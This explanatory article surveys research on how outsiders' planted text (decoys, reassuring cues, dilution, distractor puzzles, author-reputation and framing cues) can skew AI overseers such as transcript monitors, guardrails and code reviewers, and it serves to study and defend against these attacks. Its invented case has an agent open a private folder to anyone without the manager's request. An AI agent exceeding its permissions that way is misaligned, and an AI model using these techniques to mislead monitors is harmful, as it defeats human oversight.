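# How outsiders' planted content can steer what an AI overseer pays attention to

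## What is an AI overseer, and what does it mean to steer its attention?

An AI overseer is a model that checks an AI agent's actions, or material that other people have submitted, and then approves, flags, ranks or summarises them for a human reader. Software companies use overseers to vet code, and AI developers use them to watch their own agents at work. Outsiders write much of what an overseer reads, including emails, entries in shared documents, descriptions of code changes and social network posts. Planted content is text that an outsider places in this material to influence an agent or an overseer. Attention steering occurs when planted content changes what the overseer notices, ranks or flags, even though the action under review is the same.

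### How an agent takes in other people's text

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and equips with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. In each round the model reads everything so far and either writes to the user or asks for a tool call, for instance to open a file. The program carries out the call and adds what came back, the tool result, to the text that the model reads in the next round. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, write the loop as a rule of accumulation, which in words comes to this:

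context after round *k* = context after round *k* − 1 + action *k* + result *k*

The loop runs until the model ends it. The context window is the text that a model can read at one time. It holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the earlier actions and all the tool results in a single sequence, so a sentence from a stranger's document sits alongside the user's own words.

Once a tool result has brought the sentence in, it stays in the record for the rest of the run. Wen and colleagues studied how this affects planted instructions on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. In four-round runs by an undefended agent, the instructions succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. The tasks in those groups may differ in more than timing, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. Persistence also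 matters for overseers, because an overseer that rereads the record after every step rereads the planted passage each time.

### The kinds of overseer

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view (the part of the record it is given), its cadence (when it checks) and a scoring function that turns the view into a level of suspicion. The description was written for monitors of agents, but it fits other overseers well enough.

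The narrowest kind of AI overseer is a classifier that approves or blocks single actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one in its auto mode. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

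A transcript monitor sees much more. It reads the whole record of a run, often including the tool results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning, and looks for anything that should worry a person. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors full internal runs this way, including the reasoning. It also monitors all outside customers' use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour. A monitor like this reads outsiders' text wherever the agent came across it.

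Other overseers review a submission, such as code or a document, instead of watching an agent. The submission usually comes with accompanying text, and code review tools can read text of this kind written by the person under review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that the review tool PR-Agent puts the contributor's title, branch name and description into the prompt with the changed code. They add that a rival tool, CodeRabbit, also takes in commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each change.

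A malware scanner built on a language model reads a file or software package from an unknown source and judges whether it is malicious. If it is, the attacker may have written everything the scanner reads.

### A shared folder, from start to finish

In an invented case, a company that manages flats keeps a document in a shared folder, where its repair contractors update their phone numbers and available dates. Each month the office manager asks an AI agent to turn the document into a repair schedule and to let the contractors know. The agent reads the document and writes the schedule. Then, because some contractors have no account, it opens the folder to anyone with the link. The folder also holds tenants' names and the hours they are out. The manager never asked for the change and would have refused it.

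One contractor has noticed the open folder and wants it to stay open. Before the next run, they add a passage to the shared document, a long, heated account of an unpaid invoice with a hint of forgery. The passage contains no instructions for the agent. The agent reads it but doesn't use it, then writes the schedule and opens the folder as it did the month before.

A transcript monitor now reads the run and writes a report for the manager. Four paragraphs discuss the invoice as possible fraud. The change to the folder appears in the last line, among the routine steps. The manager has ten minutes and spends them calling the accountant. If the contractor had left the document alone, the report would have opened with the change to the folder.

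The contractor used a decoy, but a reassuring cue might also have worked. Such cues suggest that an item is safe without showing that it is. An example is a note in the document saying that somebody had already checked the folder's privacy settings. Dilution might have worked too, which means surrounding the relevant evidence with so much harmless material that the overseer misses it.

### Where prompt injection ends

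Prompt injection is planted content that works as an instruction to the model that reads it. Ordinary prompt injection changes what the agent does. Wen and colleagues define indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a tool result, by comparing two runs on the same request, one with a clean result and one with a contaminated result. An injection has occurred if the agent's actions or the results it receives differ between the two runs.

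*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example in which the attacker is a provider who controls only the content attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. The assistant, GPT-5, could see the user's needs and preferences. The provider's content included general directions to keep the product in focus and connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user. When only the provider's content changed, the share of simulated users who authorised the product rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average rise was 77 percentage points in the most affected environment and 34 in the least affected.

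In the folder case, the same comparison shows that the two runs match line for line except for the passage about the invoice. A benchmark that scores attacks by the agent's behaviour would record a failed attack, even though the attack damaged the overseer's report.

Prompt injection can also be attention steering, since the first term names a means and the second an effect. If the contractor had planted an instruction telling the monitor to leave the folder out of its report, and the monitor had obeyed, that would have been both. The passage about the invoice steers the monitor's attention without giving any instruction. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) makes a similar distinction in code review between attacks that hijack a model's instructions and what it calls contextual-bias injection, which skews a security judgment through the framing of the surrounding text. The difference matters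 in practice because a filter that searches tool results for hidden commands will find none in a complaint about an invoice.

### A definition, and what it leaves open

Write *O*(*a*, *c*) for the overseer's output when it reviews action *a* together with content *c*. The output can be a verdict, a score, an explanation or all of them. Let *c*′ be the same content without the planted passage. Attention steering has occurred when

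*O*(*a*, *c*) ≠ *O*(*a*, *c*′)

with *a* identical on both sides. Shahriar and colleagues use nearly the same form for code: a detector takes a context and a piece of code, the code stays constant, and they ask whether the verdict under an altered context differs from the verdict under a neutral one. The comparison is the basis of the paired test, in which an overseer sees the same item with and without the planted content.

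Language models complicate this by answering somewhat at random. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five overseers every prompt three times. Decisions differed between identical runs in 16.8% of cases for MiniMax's minimax-m2.5 and 1% for Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6. A single pair of differing verdicts from minimax-m2.5 is therefore weak evidence that changing *c* to *c*′ had any effect. The inequality has to be between the probability that the overseer flags *a* alongside *c* and the probability that it flags *a* alongside *c*′.

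Averages over many items can also hide changes in individual results. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed vulnerable code first to a prestigious author and then to a junior one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly the same share of vulnerabilities each time. However, it missed 12 vulnerabilities only under the prestigious name and 15 only under the junior one. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite influences cancelling out. They may be right, but random variation between runs would also produce roughly equal numbers of flips in each direction, and only repeated runs on the same items can distinguish the two explanations.

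The definition also covers differences that are not mistakes. If the document had contained a genuine note from the manager authorising open access, a changed verdict would have been correct. An overseer that still reports the folder but adds a warning about a planted passage has changed its output for the better. A change is harmful when the passage has no bearing on whether the action is dangerous but still makes the overseer handle the action worse.

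### What "attention" refers to

As a language model processes a piece of text, it computes weights that set how much each earlier piece contributes to the result. Engineers call this mechanism attention. Any added sentence changes some of these weights, even if it doesn't change the verdict, so a shift in the weights does not establish steering. People also use the term loosely. Wen and colleagues write that verbose context dilutes a model's attention, but their evidence is that task success fell from 44% on short tasks to 19% on long ones, and long tasks are harder for other reasons too.

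What an overseer attends to also depends on which text it receives. A monitor may see only the agent's latest message, or the record may outgrow the context window so that the program has to cut it. If the contractor's passage were long enough to push the folder change out of the monitor's input, the monitor could not judge that change. This depends on the system around the model, and an engineer can check it by looking at the input.

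An overseer can also have the decisive line in front of it and still judge something else. An experiment by Pramod and colleagues comes close to isolating this failure. In their injection tests, the agent encountered a planted instruction in every run. It obeyed in the harmful runs, and in the harmless ones it refused and finished the user's task. They measured monitors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor that read the whole conversation and scored the intent behind it reached 0.52. The same model, reading the same conversation but rating only the agent's current action, reached 0.985. The agent's actions differed between the harmful and harmless runs, so this was not attention steering. But the poor score shows how thoroughly alarming text can distract a monitor that can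 see what the agent actually did.

In this sense, attention covers the explanation as well as the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that correct verdicts on vulnerable code often come with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. Shahriar and colleagues likewise saw models switch from "safe" to "vulnerable" when given an alarming context, without identifying the real flaw. Scoring only the verdicts would count such a flag as a success. It would also count the report on the folder, since the monitor did raise an alarm about the run. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues recorded whether each rejection of flawed work named the requirement that the work had violated, and 98% did.

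Lastly, attention can mean a place in the queue for human review. Pramod and colleagues' monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10, and a person reviews whatever reaches a threshold, which the operator sets according to how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If the threshold is 7 and the planted passage lowers the score of the run with the open folder from 8 to 6, nobody reviews that run. If reviewers instead check only the day's twenty most suspicious runs, an outsider could get a similar result by raising the scores of other runs.

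Attention steering, as defined above, directly covers the last two of these meanings. The weights and the limits on what gets read can cause it.

### Willingness to flag and discrimination

Two rates describe how well an overseer flags. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Both fall if the overseer flags fewer items of each kind and rise if it flags more, so neither rate means much without the other. A single accuracy figure is even less informative, because two models can score about the same while making opposite errors. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested when models decide to call a tool, and two small models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even where it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should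 not have.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two things that such a figure mixes. It supposes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, that harmful items give more on average, and that the observer raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the harmful and harmless items lie on that scale. Willingness to flag is where the threshold sits. The measure of discrimination is *d*′, pronounced "d-prime":

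*d*′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84, and 5% gives −1.64.

Suppose an overseer flags 80% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. Its *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. If planted content then lowers its recall to 60%, how to interpret the drop depends on the share of harmless items it now flags.

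| | Recall | False positive rate | *d*′ | False positive rate after restoring 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted content | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 5% |
| Less willing to flag | 60% | 1.3% | 2.48 | about 5% |
| Poorer discrimination | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | about 14.5% |

If the false positive rate has dropped to 1.3%, the overseer still distinguishes harmful from harmless items as well as before, but flags items less readily. The operator can lower the threshold to restore 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If the false positive rate is still 5%, the overseer has lost some of its ability to distinguish them. Lowering the threshold can still bring recall back to 80%, but the overseer then flags about 145 of every 1,000 harmless items instead of 50, and no threshold restores both of the old rates.

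The repairable case can even look like an improvement. Among 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the original overseer raises 130 alarms, of which 80 are justified. The overseer that is less willing to raise alarms raises 73, of which 60 are justified. A team that tracks only the proportion of justified alarms would see it rise from 62% to 82%, while the number of harmful items missed doubles from 20 to 40.

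If an overseer gives a numerical score, its operator can move the threshold by choosing another cut-off. If it answers only yes or no, the operator has to change its instructions or the model itself. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold in four models from three developers by training each model on a steered copy of itself, and found no significant change in sensitivity, their word for discrimination. Their models were deciding whether to act, and the study didn't involve planted text, but the result supports the idea that threshold and discrimination can change separately inside a language model.

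Two studies of overseers suggest that the text around an item mostly changes how willing an overseer is to flag it. Chen and colleagues had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and made only the assistant's account of its own checking more elaborate. Where the evidence did not show which restaurant it described, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The models still caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations, and *d*′, which measures how well they distinguished flawed recommendations from sound ones, stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. Shahriar and colleagues found that recall and the false positive rate move together by nearly equal amounts. For example, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 41 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ code, and 45 points more of the harmless code, when the context included an earlier "vulnerable"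 result than when it included a "safe" one.

These results deserve some caution. In the restaurant study, the evidence against every flawed recommendation was visible and detection was close to perfect throughout, so the results reveal little about whether surrounding text would hide a subtler fault, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the code study, discrimination was poor from the start. The test set held equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless samples, and in the experiments on author names only 49% to 55% of the models' alarms were justified. On a balanced set, 50% means that recall and the false positive rate are equal, which is a *d*′ of zero. Models that can barely tell the two classes apart have almost no discrimination to lose. A loss would show in an overseer in the middle range, like the one in the table, but neither study tested one. Some of the text that the studies varied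 also did not come from an outsider. The account of the checking was attributed to the assistant, and some of the variations in the code study altered the operator's own wording of the task.

Both studies put the altered text around harmful and harmless items alike, but in real use an attacker has no reason to attach a reassuring cue to anyone else's harmless work. If only the harmful items carry the cue, recall falls to 60% while the false positive rate on everyone else's items stays at 5% (bottom row of the table). So a cue that merely makes the overseer less willing to flag items in an experiment can make it worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones in the stream the operator has to police. Lowering the threshold for everyone would cause more false positives on harmless items, so the operator does better to remove the cue or set a separate threshold for items that carry it.

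The arithmetic rests on an assumption as well. The simple *d*′ takes the evidence to be equally spread out among harmful and harmless items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out the correction for cases where the spreads differ:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × (*s* × z(recall) − z(false positive rate))

where *s* is the spread among harmless items divided by the spread among harmful ones. With *s* at 0.8, the move from 80% and 5% to 60% and 1.3% no longer leaves discrimination level; it rises from about 2.56 to 2.68. A small change in *d*′ measured at one threshold is therefore hard to interpret. Measuring recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it, which is the AUC from before, needs no assumption about spread.

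### When no verdict comes back

All these rates apply only when the overseer gives a verdict. It may instead refuse, produce output that the surrounding program cannot parse, or run out of time. What happens then depends on the program's rule for missing verdicts. If the program lets the item through, the missing verdict works like a miss. If it blocks the item, the missing verdict works like an alarm, and enough of these can halt the agent or the review queue.

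Experiments tend to exclude or retry cases where the overseer gives no usable verdict. Chen and colleagues dropped nine of 4,560 answers because they were unreadable, and Shahriar and colleagues resent the request when an answer lacked a valid verdict. Neither method would detect an attack meant to prevent an answer, although nine answers were too few to change the first study's findings and retrying is a sensible way to measure verdicts. Suppose an overseer flags 80 of 100 harmful items, passes 5 and returns nothing on 15. Its recall is 94% if the missing answers are excluded, but if the system lets unanswered items through, 20 of the 100 harmful items get past the overseer.

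## Why can irrelevant text change what a language model notices?

The contractor's complaint had nothing to do with the folder, yet it filled most of the monitor's report. Several features of how language models read could cause this. Instructions and data reach a model as one sequence, and the program around the model cuts whatever doesn't fit. Inside the model, giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the others, and the model can spend reasoning on a task it finds in the text instead of its own. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, and researchers have tested overseers much less.

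### One stream of tokens

A language model reads its context window as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers where each part begins. An AI overseer computes every word of its verdict from the whole sequence. Training teaches it to follow the operator's instructions and to treat tool results as material for review, but this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation stops a tool result from affecting the verdict.

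A language model has to infer which text is its task, partly from the text's position. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares questions placed before and after distracting text. Random chat history did the most damage when it followed the question, because models tended to answer only the last message. Random documents and misleading search results also lowered accuracy when they came before the question. The paper recommends putting tool results first and the question last.

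### Text beyond the limit

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that once an agent's record outgrows the context window, the agent starts its next turn without part of its history. Which part a monitor misses when reading the same record depends on how the program cuts the record to fit.

Suppose a monitor can read 100,000 tokens. Its instructions take 3,000 and the agent's run takes 90,000, so everything fits. If an outsider's passage adds 20,000 tokens, the total rises to 113,000 and the program has to drop 13,000. If it drops the oldest part of the run, the monitor never sees what the agent did first. If it instead caps each tool result at 5,000 tokens, it cuts most of the passage and keeps the rest of the run.

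Some developers cut the middle of long inputs, reasoning that models use it poorly. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that this doesn't follow, because text that is hard to use may still contain the answer, and cutting it makes the answer impossible to find.

Some overseers can take in only a small amount of text at once. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails, which are models that label a request or a reply as safe or unsafe. The study excluded one guardrail, Llama Guard 2, from the trials with eight or more retrieved documents because most of the inputs exceeded the model's length limit.

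### Competition for weight

Attention weights start as scores for how relevant each earlier token is to the next one. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For token *i* among *N* tokens with scores *s*₁ to *s*_N,

*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*_N))

The attention weights of all the tokens share one denominator, so each new token, however irrelevant, takes some weight from all the others. Suppose one token carries the decisive evidence and scores 5, while *n* background tokens score 0. The relevant token's weight is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*), or about 148 / (148 + *n*).

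| Background tokens (*n*) | Weight of the relevant token | Weight after adding 100 tokens that score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.14% |

The last column shows the effect of adding a short passage that resembles what the overseer is looking for. Each token in the passage gets as much weight as 55 background tokens. In the shortest text, the passage cuts the relevant token's weight from 13% to 2.2%, whereas another 100 background tokens would have cut it only to 12%. In the longest text, the background tokens have already diluted the relevant token's weight so much that the passage changes little.

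*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink as the number of tokens grows. The relevant token keeps its share only if its lead in score grows with the logarithm of the length, according to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). In the example, that is 2.3 more points for each tenfold increase in background. The same paper analyses an alternative to softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the relevant token's weight.

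The example is simplified. A real model has many attention heads in each of many layers, and each head computes its own scores, so one head can give substantial weight to a token that the others give little. Real background tokens also vary in their scores. And attention weights are an unreliable guide to what drove an answer, because a heavily weighted token may contribute little information, or later layers may discard what it contributes.

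In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured both the dilution and this gap between attention weights and answers. They trained a small model (600 million parameters) to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. As the collection grew towards 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. At that size, the model named the right document for only 0.2% of one set of queries. Yet at every size, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. Adjusting the softmax for length and limiting how many documents some layers could attend to raised accuracy on those queries from 0.2% to 20%, about the same as a conventional search model built on the same base model. The training collections had only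 256 documents, so the collapse may apply less to models whose training included very long inputs.

Passages that resemble the evidence behave much as the table's last column suggests. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the input at a fixed length and varied the share of passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. The rest was filler or random Wikipedia text. Leaving out the instructions, their formula for the weight on the relevant passage is

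*w*(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*)

where *p* is the share of misleading passages, *a* is the pull that the distracting text would have if all of it were filler, and *b* is its pull if all of it were misleading. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 50, the weight drops from 50% to 14% as *p* goes from zero to a tenth, and the remaining nine tenths take it down only to 2%.

Accuracy followed a similar curve in most of their tests. In one, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss came within the first tenth. Removing misleading passages helped mainly by shortening the input, unless nearly all of them were removed. If the same holds for AI overseers, a filter that catches half of an outsider's misleading passages may restore little of the lost accuracy.

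Dilution doesn't explain the whole effect, though. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces how irrelevant text of up to 300 tokens disturbs a model's recall of facts. The text lowered the model's score for the correct answer, but the effect levelled off at about 50 tokens, whereas the effect of dilution alone would have kept growing. Moving the text within the prompt made no clear difference. In that experiment, the content of the text mattered more than its length or position.

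### A second task in the text

In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when planted text gives a model something else to solve. They tested six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted a competition maths problem, a programming challenge, a logic puzzle, a bracket-matching exercise or some simple arithmetic into the input. Each came with an instruction that conflicted with the real task, such as to give one of two answers a higher score, so these were prompt injections. For comparison, the researchers also planted instructions without a puzzle.

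The models worked on five kinds of real task, including general knowledge and mathematics. Judging which of two answers is better is the task closest to an overseer's work, while calling tools shows most clearly what the puzzles added. The ranges below cover the five kinds of puzzle.

| Accuracy (%) | Judging: clean | Judging: puzzle | Judging: instruction only | Tool calls: clean | Tool calls: puzzle | Tool calls: instruction only |
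|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 80–83 | 85 | 55 | 53–54 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | at most 1 | 3 | 50 | 9–44 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 54 | 2–21 | 12 | 33 | 20–27 | 34 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 69 | at most 2 | under 1 | 56 | 35–53 | 57 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 71 | at most 3 | 1 | 56 | 36–49 | 55 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 61 | at most 4 | under 1 | 28 | 19–21 | 22 |

In the judging task, scores for four of the six models fell almost to zero, and the instruction alone lowered scores about as much as the puzzles did. A judge that was only distracted would still pick the better answer some of the time, so scores this low suggest that the models did what the planted text demanded or failed to return usable judgments.

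The tool-calling results are better evidence that a puzzle takes up reasoning. The instruction alone barely affected Qwen-3-8B, but adding the puzzles lowered its score by 6 to 19 points and increased its average output from about 400 tokens to between 620 and 2,190. The puzzles did not have to be difficult, since simple arithmetic also did serious damage in several tasks. Placement had a clearer effect than difficulty. Across all the tests, accuracy fell by an average of 60% with the planted text at the end of the prompt, 53% in the middle and 49% at the start.

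The researchers had another language model check the reasoning and the answers separately for distraction, defined as following the planted instruction or spending any words solving the puzzle. In the judging task, depending on the puzzle, it marked 66% to 90% of Qwen-3-8B's reasoning traces and at least 98% of its answers as distracted. For Claude, it marked 0% to 11% of the reasoning traces and 24% to 79% of the answers. Claude's accuracy hardly changed, so many of those answers must have addressed the puzzle and still reached the right judgment.

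A second classification counted the distracted cases in which the model worked on the planted task in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. These ranged from 30% of distracted cases for Claude and DeepSeek-Llama-8B to 75% for DeepSeek-R1. Someone who read only the final answer would often see no sign of the distraction.

As a defence, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the four smaller models on about 5,100 examples of staying on task, then on 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses. Qwen-3-8B's judging accuracy under attack rose from about 6% to 57%, compared with 69% on clean inputs after the same training. Under attack, Qwen-3-4B reached 32% and Phi-4-reasoning-mini 15%, while DeepSeek-Llama-8B fell from 5% to 3%. The training examples contained the same kinds of puzzle as the tests, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds. The six models date from the first half of 2025,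 so their near-zero scores may not reflect how current models perform.

### Long inputs in question answering

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at either end. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

More recent models still show the position effect, but to very different degrees. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school maths problems placed in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the other text consisted of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% on problems at the end but 8% on those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. For three other 2026 releases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6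 and GLM-5.1, scores in the middle were within 4 points of those at the end.

When the surrounding text consisted of unsolved problems, all four newer models lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models in the study back to within 4 points of their end-position scores, which is evidence that position caused the loss. But the researchers moved the question itself and surrounded it with other questions, so some of the loss may reflect confusion over which one to answer. An overseer's operator can keep the question in a fixed place, so that only the evidence moves.

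The part of a text where models do worst depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to supply a word or a paragraph-level answer. When they had to fit a missing sentence into a document, most did best in the middle, which the paper attributes to shallow cues such as overlapping words.

Meaningless text has a different effect, making a model more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions and sampled each model's answers repeatedly. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But after correcting for random variation, its accuracy fell by between 4 and 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, while it rose on others. Mistral-Large-3's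 accuracy fell by as much as 53 points on its worst-affected tenth. There was almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more, but in either direction. An outsider who adds gibberish therefore can't count on moving a verdict the way they want. More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

### Long inputs and overseers

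There is less evidence on overseers, and it comes from older models. She et al. gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia text attached. The added text changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from about 3% for the steadiest guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails let through rose by about 7 percentage points. The researchers ran the guardrails at the setting that removes most randomness, so chance should explain few of the changes. When the guardrails judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

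A single document caused most of the changes, and adding up to ten caused few more. This is hard to explain if dilution is the main cause, and looks more like the early levelling-off in *The Intrusion Pathway*. For most of the guardrails that judged replies, relevant documents had a slightly larger effect than random ones. Asking for more reasoning, or warning the guardrail about the added text, helped only slightly.

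Length alone makes some overseers less accurate, but not others. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave seven monitors two runs of the same request and told them to block the reply if a stated value differed between the runs, since a difference meant that another customer's data had leaked. As the synthetic transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of accuracy and ended up barely better than chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short transcripts did not predict which monitors would fail, so an operator has to test a monitor at the transcript lengths expected in use.

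Overseers also miss things when nothing distracts them. In another of Xu's experiments, nine monitors read a two-line exchange in which the leaked value was plainly the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case. The monitors averaged 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Xu told them to check whether the value suited the field, the average rose to 84%.

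## Do comments and descriptions around code change a reviewer's verdict?

Comments and descriptions around code can change a reviewer's verdict. Code review offers the best-controlled evidence of this because researchers can run paired tests on code for which they know the right verdict. When programmers fix a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), the old version of the function serves as the harmful item and the fixed version as its harmless counterpart. In such tests, the effect of the surrounding words ranges from nothing measurable to the loss of nearly all of a model's detections.

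### Reputation, framing and earlier scans

Shahriar and colleagues asked eight models for a yes-or-no verdict on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and on the fixed version of each. The 970 Python and 1,242 Java functions they added were all vulnerable, so those results can show changes in recall but not in false alarms.

The text around the code contained one of three cues, each corresponding to a bias psychologists have found in people. The cue for the halo effect, in which one good impression influences unrelated judgments, was a claim that either an expert or a beginner had written the code. The cue for the framing effect, in which how a choice is presented changes the decision, was an emphasis on either the benefit of clearing safe code or the harm of missing a flaw. The cue for the anchoring effect, in which people stay close to the first information they receive, was a claim that an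 earlier automated scan had found the code either safe or vulnerable. Each cue had a second wording, to check that the effect didn't depend on one phrase.

The researchers measured each effect by the recall gap:

recall gap = recall with the alarming cue − recall with the reassuring cue

Mistral Small 3, for instance, caught 88% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when they were attributed to a beginner and 64% when they were attributed to an expert, a gap of 24 points. A negative gap means the model caught more with the reassuring cue.

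To compare models, the researchers divided each gap by the model's recall with neutral wording. The average was 18.4% for author reputation, 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for earlier scans. The researchers acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on the neutral-wording recall. A 20-point gap is 61% of that recall for DeepSeek V3.1, which caught 33% of the C and C++ flaws with neutral wording, but 22% for LLaMA 4, which caught 91%.

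The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the gaps for five of the eight on the C and C++ code, in percentage points:

| | Author: security expert or beginner | Author: strong or weak record on performance | Framing: benefit or cost | Scan: safe or vulnerable | Checks: passed or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | −9 | 22 |
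| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 1 | 21 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 14 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Framing was the only cue that moved all eight models in the expected direction. Outsiders have the least control over this cue, because the operator normally writes the reviewer's instructions. But a contributor could still use the description of a change to mention the problems that false alarms cause, and the reviewer would read it.

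Comparing each version with neutral wording shows how much each contributes to the gap. Stressing the benefit of clearing safe code cut recall by 25 points on average, while stressing the harm of a missed flaw changed it by less than 1. Of Mistral's 24-point gap, the expert's name accounted for 18 points and the beginner's name for 6. An attacker would choose the reassuring version, so in these cases most of the measured gap matters for security. The split differed for other wordings. For example, when the author's reputation concerned performance instead of security, a poor record affected Mistral more than a good one.

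Some cues moved GPT-5.2's verdicts in the opposite direction from the one they suggested. It flagged more code with an expert's name attached than with neutral wording, and its recall fell by 9 points when an earlier scan had supposedly found the code vulnerable. The researchers don't explain why. Cues can also change individual verdicts while leaving the overall gap near zero. Claude's verdicts on individual functions flipped in both directions, and the changes largely cancelled out.

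The effect also depended on the kind of flaw. Some flaws, such as freeing the same memory twice, have a recognisable form. Others, such as a possible division by zero, can be found only by following values through the function. Author reputation moved recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that require such reasoning and 9 points for the recognisable ones, while earlier scans moved it by 17 and 10. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the harder cases lie closer to the model's threshold, so a small influence can change the verdict.

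Chance doesn't explain the large gaps, because results typically varied by about 3 points between runs when the researchers repeated the tests three times on 360 of the C and C++ functions with seven of the models. When they added reassuring cues to the text a contributor would control in a simulated review tool, the models lost 16% to 97% of their earlier detections.

### More alarms without better detection

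As the first section explained, the cues changed the models' willingness to flag, but their discrimination (*d*′) stayed about the same. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in false positives against the recall gap for all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording. The fitted line had a slope of 0.994, so each additional point of recall came with about one additional point of false positives.

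Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, stayed close to 50%. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, that is what two nearly equal rates produce:

precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate)

LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and 91% of the fixed ones when the wording was neutral. When the wording stressed the benefit of clearing safe code, it flagged 54% of the vulnerable functions and 57% of the fixed ones, and its precision went from 50% to 49%.

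Beginners may write more flaws than experts, so a careful reviewer could reasonably read their code more closely. Shahriar and colleagues argue that this does not explain the changed verdicts, because closer reading should not turn up a vulnerability in a patched function, yet false alarms rose as fast as detections. They also looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 flagged only when an expert's name was attached. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two and was wrong about five.

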